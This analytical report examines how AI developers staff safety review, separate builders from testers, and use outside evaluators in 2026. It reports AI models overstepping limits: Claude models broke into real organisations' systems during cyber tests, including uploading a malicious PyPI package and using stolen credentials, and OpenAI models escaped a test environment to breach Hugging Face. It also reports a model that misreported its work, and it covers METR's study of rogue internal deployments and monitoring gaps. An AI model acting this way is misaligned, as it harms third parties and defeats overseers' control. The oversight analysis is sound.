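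In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Without such a request, the company must obtain a review only if the report both covers a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has a public version that omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions.

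The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the review and the managers above them must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with it and similar companies, the same kind of dependence that made the Gujarat auditors unreliable.

The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The two executives may therefore decide before any outside comments arrive. Anthropic says it will try to have the external review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

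Since July, the company may also divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each part has at least one reviewer. This makes it easier to find the right expertise. But an argument that a model is safe often relies on several kinds of evidence, and if each outside reviewer reads only one part, none of them may notice that two parts don't fit together. In May 2026, before this change, METR (2026) reviewed only the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its opinion changed.

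The Trust had not used its new power by the time of the August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi argued that the Trust should at least use it for the next report. The trustees may have been satisfied with the internal review or reluctant to slow the company down. Outsiders can't tell which, because the policy doesn't require the Trust to explain why it hasn't used the power.

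### OpenAI's safety team in 2026

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was still advertising for a head of Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). In July the company moved its safety work back into research, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left. OpenAI split up the Preparedness team at the end of that month.

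#### Two accounts of what happened to Preparedness

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI disputed this on 18 August, when a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

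Neither side disputes that each subject now has its own leader, or that OpenAI still assesses these risks. Nobody appears to have lost their job, and Scandinaro stayed to work on the implications of self-improving AI. Much of the disagreement is about whether the arrangement still counts as a team.

Settling that would require knowing whether Preparedness still has its own manager, staff and budget. In its reply, OpenAI doesn't mention a head of Preparedness. The only person it names as responsible for all three subjects is Jain, whose job covers safety as a whole. That seems closer to the Financial Times' description, but a short statement to a reporter may leave out a lot.

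#### Where the dual role went

The head of Preparedness already had a dual role before the reorganisation, being responsible for both the evaluations and the mitigations. If the subject leaders now have both duties for their own subjects, the dual role has moved down from one manager to several. Jain would have it as well, because they all report to her. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether different people build and test each safeguard within a subject.

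Who Jain reports to also matters. OpenAI's research organisation develops the models, so if the head of safety reports to the head of research, the executive who wants a model finished can influence the pay and promotion of the person who may object to it. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who presented the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development." This integration brings safety staff closer to both the decisions that shape a model and the people whose work they have to criticise.

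The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave the release decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose. An internal Safety Advisory Group first examined the evidence and made a recommendation, and a board committee oversaw the process. It is less clear how this has worked since the reorganisation. According to The Next Web, OpenAI did not disclose who decided to slow one of its models in August 2026.

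### One risk team or one for each subject

The Next Web gives a fair account of why a company might want to spread this work out. A central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and then forget them, and the people who write its assessments may not know the models best. Biological risk specialists who work next to the engineers building the biological safeguards can see a problem early and get it fixed. Many security departments have moved in this direction and considered it an improvement.

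The subjects also have less in common than their shared name suggests. An expert on pathogens can do little to assess an attack on a computer network. A manager who leads both groups will have to take at least one group's work largely on trust.

A single team is better placed to assess the combined risk. If each of three subject leaders accepts a 2% chance that their safeguards will fail badly in the coming year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad failure is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Each leader's decision may be reasonable, but somebody has to decide whether the company should accept 5.9%.

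The failures may well not be independent, since one new jailbreak could defeat the filters in all three subjects. In the extreme case, the chance of any failure would still be 2%, but all three safeguards would fail at once. Subject leaders who rarely meet might not notice that they all relied on the same filter, or that their standards differed, so that a model passed in one subject on evidence that would have failed it in another.

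Separate teams also lose the benefit of pooling. If the invented developer divided its ten people among three subjects, each team would have three or four. It would also be hard to keep builders and attackers apart on teams that small, so each person could easily end up doing both jobs.

Accountability may be the most practical reason for having one team. When a named team makes an assessment, regulators, reporters and the company's own staff know whom to question about it. But a company can abolish a central team with a single decision. The Next Web counts Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI has disbanded, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Specialists spread across the company are harder to remove all at once, although outsiders are less likely to notice if their number slowly falls.

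The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Working closely with the engineers helps most with finding and fixing flaws, which a specialist can do one subject at a time. An overall view matters most for deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI could keep its subject leaders and also ask a few people who are not responsible for any of the safeguards to compare the leaders' assessments. Its Safety Advisory Group might already do this, if enough of its members are independent of the subject teams.

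### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have published less about their staff than about their procedures. The documents described here date from 2025, and any of the four companies may have reorganised since.

Google's model cards for Gemini 2.5 describe specialist red teams and evaluators who work outside the team that develops the model. The evaluators give the developers their general findings but withhold the test prompts so that the developers can't train the model to pass. The same precaution failed at Y-12, where guards saw the attacks in advance. The results go to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which makes the release decisions. The company's chief operating officer co-chaired the council in 2025. The model cards do not identify the evaluators' managers or who may take evaluators off a test when an incident occurs.

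Microsoft has had a dedicated AI Red Team since 2018. It attacks products that other parts of the company build, so its members mostly don't test their own work, but they sometimes work closely with the builders. For the Phi-3 language models, the red team attacked a model, the developers retrained it, and the red team attacked it again, in what Microsoft calls a break-fix cycle. This resembles a series of purple exercises. A red team that has helped with several rounds of repairs may become attached to the result, though less than the people who made the repairs. Under Microsoft's framework for its most capable models, the executives responsible for AI governance, or people they appoint, decide whether to deploy a model.

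Meta's Frontier AI Framework has a leadership team decide whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. People from several disciplines contribute to the risk assessment. The framework does not establish a separate group to argue against a release, so it is hard to tell how much challenge work the leaders receive from people who did not help build the model.

xAI said in its risk management framework that it intended to appoint a "risk owner" for each major area of risk, responsible for reducing it. This makes it clear whom to blame if nobody acts. But if the owner also judges whether the risk has been reduced enough, the same person is both protecting the deployment and challenging it.

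### The developers by form of dual role

The table sorts the six developers by whether the dual role falls to one person, one team or one manager. It relies on what the companies and reporters have published, so a company marked "none evident" may still have dual roles.

| Developer | Who challenges the safeguards or the safety case | Who decides on release | Form of dual role |
|---|---|---|---|
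| Anthropic | Attackers in the Safeguards team; the Stress-Testing team | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One team for attacks on filters; none evident for reviews of risk reports |
| OpenAI | Staff under the subject leaders; the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or someone they choose, under the 2025 framework | One manager, and probably one team in each subject |
| Google DeepMind | Red teams and evaluators outside model development | Responsibility and Safety Council | None evident |
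| Microsoft | AI Red Team | Executives responsible for AI governance, or people they appoint | None evident |
| Meta | Not clear | A leadership team | Not enough information |
| xAI | Not clear | Not clear | Possibly one person for each risk |

Individuals probably do both jobs at more of these companies than the table shows. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to divide the jobs less clearly than Google or Microsoft, partly because their job advertisements reveal what individual employees do. A model card describes a test but not the evaluator's other work, which may include repairing filters.

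At every company the two jobs eventually come under the same person, if only the chief executive. Arrangements differ in how many people can learn of a disagreement before it reaches that person. When an engineer at Anthropic attacks their own filter, the engineer may be the only person who knows of any disagreement. When the Stress-Testing team criticises a risk report, its criticism goes to the chief executive, the board and the Trust. At OpenAI, the subject leader could settle a dispute between the testers and builders of a biological safeguard, and Jain might hear only the result.

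## Has challenge survived launches and incidents at AI developers?

A company can keep its reviewers separate from its engineers and still have too few reviewers when a launch and an incident fall in the same month. Launches and incidents overlapped in this way several times at AI developers in 2026. The developers have published a good deal about what they tested, found and postponed, but much less about who did the work or what other work those people put aside. So none of these cases shows by itself that a dual role caused a failure.

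### How many safety staff are there?

The broadest public count of safety staff dates from March 2026. For the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wanted to compare AI companies' safety claims with their staffing. The companies declined to give figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. The firm found 373 such people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

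According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai counted fellows on temporary contracts, bug bounty participants and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". Including them inflates the count, but searching public profiles misses anyone who doesn't advertise what they do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but gave none of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 for its own staff left out many people whose daily work is reducing risk.

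Both sides could be right. Anthropic counts a filter engineer on a product team as doing safety work, but a search of job titles may miss that engineer. Someone who spends one day a week on safeguards could be counted as one person, as a fifth of a person or not at all.

Figures for single companies are even less reliable. Mentat's blog post *Safety's rounding error* lists about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those numbers came from the same count, Google DeepMind would have only about 50 safety staff among roughly 4,000 employees. That seems low for a company with specialist red teams and evaluators, so the numbers are probably based on different definitions.

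The count also combines protective and challenge work. Glass.ai included work ranging from aligning models with human values to securing them and protecting users' mental health. A developer could therefore double its total by hiring engineers to build filters, without adding any reviewers.

Demand for both jobs also appears to be rising. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles grew within a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. These are shares of vacancies, so safety hiring may have grown too, but every customer the new salespeople win adds traffic to monitor. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. If each improvement needs its own review, reviews will be due about twice as often.

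Developers can meet some of this demand with automated monitoring. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had added 20% to its computing costs for safety monitoring when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. Such monitoring may free staff for challenge work, though people still have to read the alerts.

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

Complaints about rushed testing predate these figures. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) reported that OpenAI launched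 the GPT-4.1 family that same month without the usual safety report because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

These reports document shorter testing periods, which don't necessarily mean fewer hours of work. Forty people testing for a week work as many hours as ten people testing for four weeks, but they lose the chance to run slow attacks or to attack again after engineers have fixed the first round of flaws. A test could be short because there were too few testers or because nobody would move the launch date.

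David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and blamed the company's culture. In an essay quoted in Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds*, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He had overseen the reports for 12 launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*, and objected in particular to "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and then strengthens the safeguards.

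Iterative deployment replaces some of the challenge work before a launch with protective work after it. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's role gave him a close view of the reviews, but his complaint is one person's judgement and doesn't establish how many hours any review lost.

Anthropic had a similar departure in February 2026, when Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, left and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Mint.

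### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests, all from the same outside partner, required the models to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

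#### What the first search missed

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. It found three incidents and published them on 30 July. But the search had missed some transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling files for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. As in the 2025 pilot review, Anthropic discovered its mistake while preparing to show its work to an outsider.

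The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, 3,400 times as many as before. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

People could not have done this by hand. Reviewing 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 153,000 hours, or more than seven years for the invented developer's ten safety staff. A minute would be far too short to review the runs that went wrong, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

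#### What the first analysis got wrong

Speed affected Anthropic's judgement as well as its search. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on. It regretted relying on the models' own statements and said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

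This is good evidence that urgency made a review less thorough, but the pressure came from public disclosure rather than a launch or safeguard repairs. It is hard to fault the company for telling the public early, and it later corrected the analysis.

In the longer investigation, staff restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, with altered evidence, and examined their internal activity. They also built simulations of what had happened. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and added tests for it.

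#### Who did the work

In its summary of the investigation, Anthropic does not name the team that searched the transcripts or say how many hours it spent. The files included everything from the company's Frontier Red Team, but the red team did not necessarily examine them. The methods are typical of alignment and interpretability research, so people with those skills probably put other work aside. It is unclear whether that work included reviews of upcoming models.

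It is also unclear whether anyone searched for failures in tests or monitoring they had set up themselves. METR's separate investigation, initially for eight weeks, gave Anthropic some protection against the risk of people checking their own work, because the company agreed to let METR read transcripts and talk to employees.

### Eleven months without filters

Another gap at Anthropic lasted much longer. The company pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers for use in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms these contractors used. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they had about 133 million exchanges with the models, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

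The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off blocking and logging, so nobody monitoring the filters would have seen the traffic. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that would have stopped even a relatively unsophisticated attacker.

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that the contractors and other users of the platforms had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere.

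#### A blind spot or a shortage?

Anthropic had published a risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. It has since acknowledged that the report did not consider these platforms, and has raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". Reviewers who check an argument line by line can easily miss what it leaves out. More review time would have helped only if someone had used it to ask which traffic bypassed the filters.

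That makes this look more like a shared blind spot than a case of urgent work displacing review. A staff shortage could still have contributed, since busy people seldom look for systems that nobody has asked about, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

A second failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026, when an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, although the route had been open for several weeks. Its protective staff could evidently act fast once they knew about a problem, but in both cases nobody had checked where the problem was earlier.

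Challenge work may have made the platforms harder to protect. Red-teamers often need a model's filters switched off, and their prompts look much like a real attacker's. Anthropic thought that before April a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. A company that recruits more red-teamers has to vet them and log what they do, which adds to the protective work.

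An instance of Claude that reviewed a draft of the August report found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called its criticisms fair and thought two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it published the report without doing so. By Claude's account, senior staff had argued both for and against raising the risk rating for misalignment. They did raise it, so the disagreement at least reached the people who decided.

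### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI dealt with a breach and a major launch in the same summer. In July, two of its models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

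Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, over concerns about the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that the company slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time.

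OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first of those reports. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. So testing had affected the release, and at least some of the time went to strengthening safeguards. It is less clear how much time went to attacking the strengthened version.

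Some of the written review came after the launch. Six days later, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report for the model. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Anyone deciding whether to release Astra would have wanted to know both. The people who decided may have known already, in which case only the published version was incomplete.

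In September OpenAI also began a much broader review of what its models had done during training and evaluation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. It introduced new monitoring for its agents and required engineers to take stricter precautions when testing. It also promised to invest more in safeguards and alignment, but that could mean people, computing power or both. As with Anthropic, there is more public information about the size of the task than about how many people worked on it.

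### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. The company had planned to launch it in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

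The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at long tasks without human help, but it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*. It sometimes went beyond what a user had asked for without permission and was more likely to misreport what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

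This is probably the strongest public evidence that challenge work can stop a launch at OpenAI. It also counts against a simple version of the worry about dual roles, because Jain is responsible for both protective and challenge work, and the findings still reached the people who could act on them.

Several things made the decision easier, though. Testers could compare the new model with the old one, so they could report a measured decline rather than a suspicion. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and had just added two more models to the range, so customers still had something new to buy. The company also expected to reuse the model's base for further training. Finally, a model that ignores its instructions and misreports its work is a worse product, apart from any danger it poses.

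The harder case would be a model that customers want, that has no close substitute, and that raises concerns reviewers cannot yet measure. The halt is also weak evidence about staffing, because good reviewers may have had enough time, or the decline may have been large enough for a rushed team to notice.

### Can delay make up for missing staff?

A company that can't find more reviewers can give the ones it has more time. The invented developer's team has 400 hours a week, and protecting the model already in public use takes 250, which leaves 150 for work on the successor. That work needs 270 hours a week for six weeks, or 1,620 hours in total. At 150 hours a week, it would take nearly eleven weeks. Postponing the release by about five weeks would therefore make up for the shortage, if everyone could do every task.

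If only the two attack specialists could do the challenge work, it would take thirteen and a half weeks, and the company would have to delay the release by seven and a half weeks. Both estimates also assume that protective work stays at its usual level and that no other model is waiting for review. If the company plans a release every six weeks, delaying one would leave it short of staff for the next.

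#### Six weeks before pretraining

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. Amodei wanted the time to strengthen security and improve alignment. According to WPXI, he said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

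A delay at this stage can do little to help review the new model, because there is no model yet to attack. Reviewers can examine the training plan, and attackers can try to break into the systems that will hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but most of the benefit should go to people who build protections. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company's stock market prospectus had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in October, describing it as a step against theft of the weights.

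Anthropic added people as well as time, moving dozens of technical staff from improving models to alignment and security and planning to move more than 100 others. That is a large change compared with Glass.ai's count of 119, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of work. Amodei also reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but that total doesn't show how staff divided their hours between finding and fixing, or whether the same people did both.

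Some of Anthropic's critics had wanted such pauses to be used for protection. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September, before this delay, that companies should use the extra time for "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing. A company that followed this advice could become safer without giving its reviewers any extra time.

#### Two or three days

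The delay may also postpone dangerous capabilities by less time than it appears to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and produced a median estimate of only two to three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so when pretraining starts, the company can presumably use better methods and recover most of the lost time.

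The estimate depends on a model of how AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland describes similar projections from that model as highly uncertain. A head of safety would also ask a different question. Even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later, engineers still have six more weeks to secure the computers before this particular training run, though they gain only three days to prepare for the wider problem.

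Another of Anthropic's measures causes less delay and may help reviewers more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on future models. Safety work is exempt, so people can study the model during the wait. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four.

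A 14-day wait would give the invented developer's two attack specialists 160 hours to work on the successor, a third of what they had planned. Somebody would need to guarantee those hours, because attacks on the public models would continue during the wait and could take up their time.

Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Improving the filters is protective work, but somebody has to attack them to find out whether they have improved enough. If the engineers who train the filters also decide when they are good enough, the length of the pause will depend on the engineers' judgement of their own work.

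## Can outside evaluators or AI systems supply the missing reviewers?

If the engineers who train a filter shouldn't decide when it is good enough, somebody else has to attack it. A developer that can't hire more reviewers can invite people from other organisations or give part of the work to AI models. The largest developers tried both in 2026.

### From finished models to work inside the company

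Outside groups have tested AI models for years, usually shortly before release and on the developer's terms. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and that it reviewed and approved what they published.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on monitoring and procedures that outsiders can't examine by sending the model prompts. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive or resist their developers, therefore wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer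 with the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its reasoning seems sound.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic's tests put models into long, high-stakes simulations, and VentureBeat quotes the company as saying that no single team can explore every useful idea for such tests. Reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks well. OpenAI's o3 also did better on alignment than a Claude model, which suggests that the testers did not simply favour their own products.

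An exchange like this keeps people from reviewing their own work, but it doesn't add reviewers. If the hypothetical developer swapped its two attack specialists for a competitor's two for a week, each company would still get 80 hours of attacks. The visitors would know less about the safeguards than the people they replaced, and few companies would show a competitor their training code.

### A month at four developers

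METR had more inside access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

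METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR's pilot used scarce reviewers efficiently because one group put similar questions to four companies. The companies could not veto the public report, but each could leave the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. They could also remove private details, and METR mentioned the removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

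METR acknowledged that it accepted this because its work depends on good relations with developers, which affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly defensible nor central to the assessment. METR takes no payment from developers, so it lacks the Gujarat auditors' financial motive, but a developer that dislikes its findings can still refuse it access next time.

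### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement, with METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Arrangement | People and duration | Access to systems and staff | Who chooses the questions | Who controls publication |
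|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Apparently METR | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed models, code and training records; staff selected by OpenAI | Apollo tests four agreed claims | Apollo, but OpenAI can ask for redactions |
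| METR at OpenAI | Not clear | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR, within that run | METR, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Number not clear; six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents; researchers who can explain them | Transluce, within an agreed scope | Transluce, but with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
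| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not clear | Models' internal workings, including during training | Agreed aims, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire will publish some findings; detailed terms not clear |

METR has much more freedom at Anthropic than any of the four groups has at OpenAI. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR's six people have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic can't veto their findings. If Anthropic removes something, METR can object publicly without revealing what it was.

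Anthropic plans to give its outside evaluators three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

At OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards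 Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo considers its right to explain the limits of its work publicly essential to the deal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually complete terms for an outside assessment. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so managers can't keep Transluce's criticisms from it.

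Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will be closer to a contractor than a reviewer. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the company's models. This may be useful, but it helps the people who build the safeguards more than those who have to challenge them.

#### The critics and OpenAI's reply

The main complaint is that OpenAI promised more than it delivered. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. thezvi welcomed the agreements but observed that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator without the authority to check this could not find out whether incidents had taken staff time away from reviews.

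Other critics focused on conversations with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under such a rule, an employee with a complaint about their manager would probably stay silent, and the private interviews that METR sought for its 2025 review of Anthropic would be difficult.

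Apollo's evaluators also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Staff may be cautious anyway. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why the company was negotiating over small improvements in access when its chief executive had already promised much more.

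Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could approve evaluators in many cases and set different terms for each group. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than that.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that there is a process for obtaining official statements about things they learn informally. Developers also have reason to be cautious, because METR works with several competing companies and an evaluator could carry valuable secrets from one to another, even by accident.

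OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have at least improved. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each had one researcher test the monitoring of OpenAI's internal AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several gaps, and that OpenAI says it has since patched those affecting its production safeguards. The pair could publish only a broad summary and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The November agreements with Apollo and Transluce let evaluators explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions.

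#### What redactions can remove

Even an evaluator with extensive access may be unable to publish its evidence. Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview Anthropic researchers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a project separate from the six embedded evaluators. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

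Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would hurt the company commercially and help others go faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic would benefit from making it even if it were wrong, and outsiders can't tell whether it is.

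The access still produced disagreements the public would not otherwise have heard. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" how quickly Anthropic's progress was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider can therefore contradict a developer under these terms, but readers have to take more of the reasoning on trust than if they could see the data.

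### How much staff time do evaluators take?

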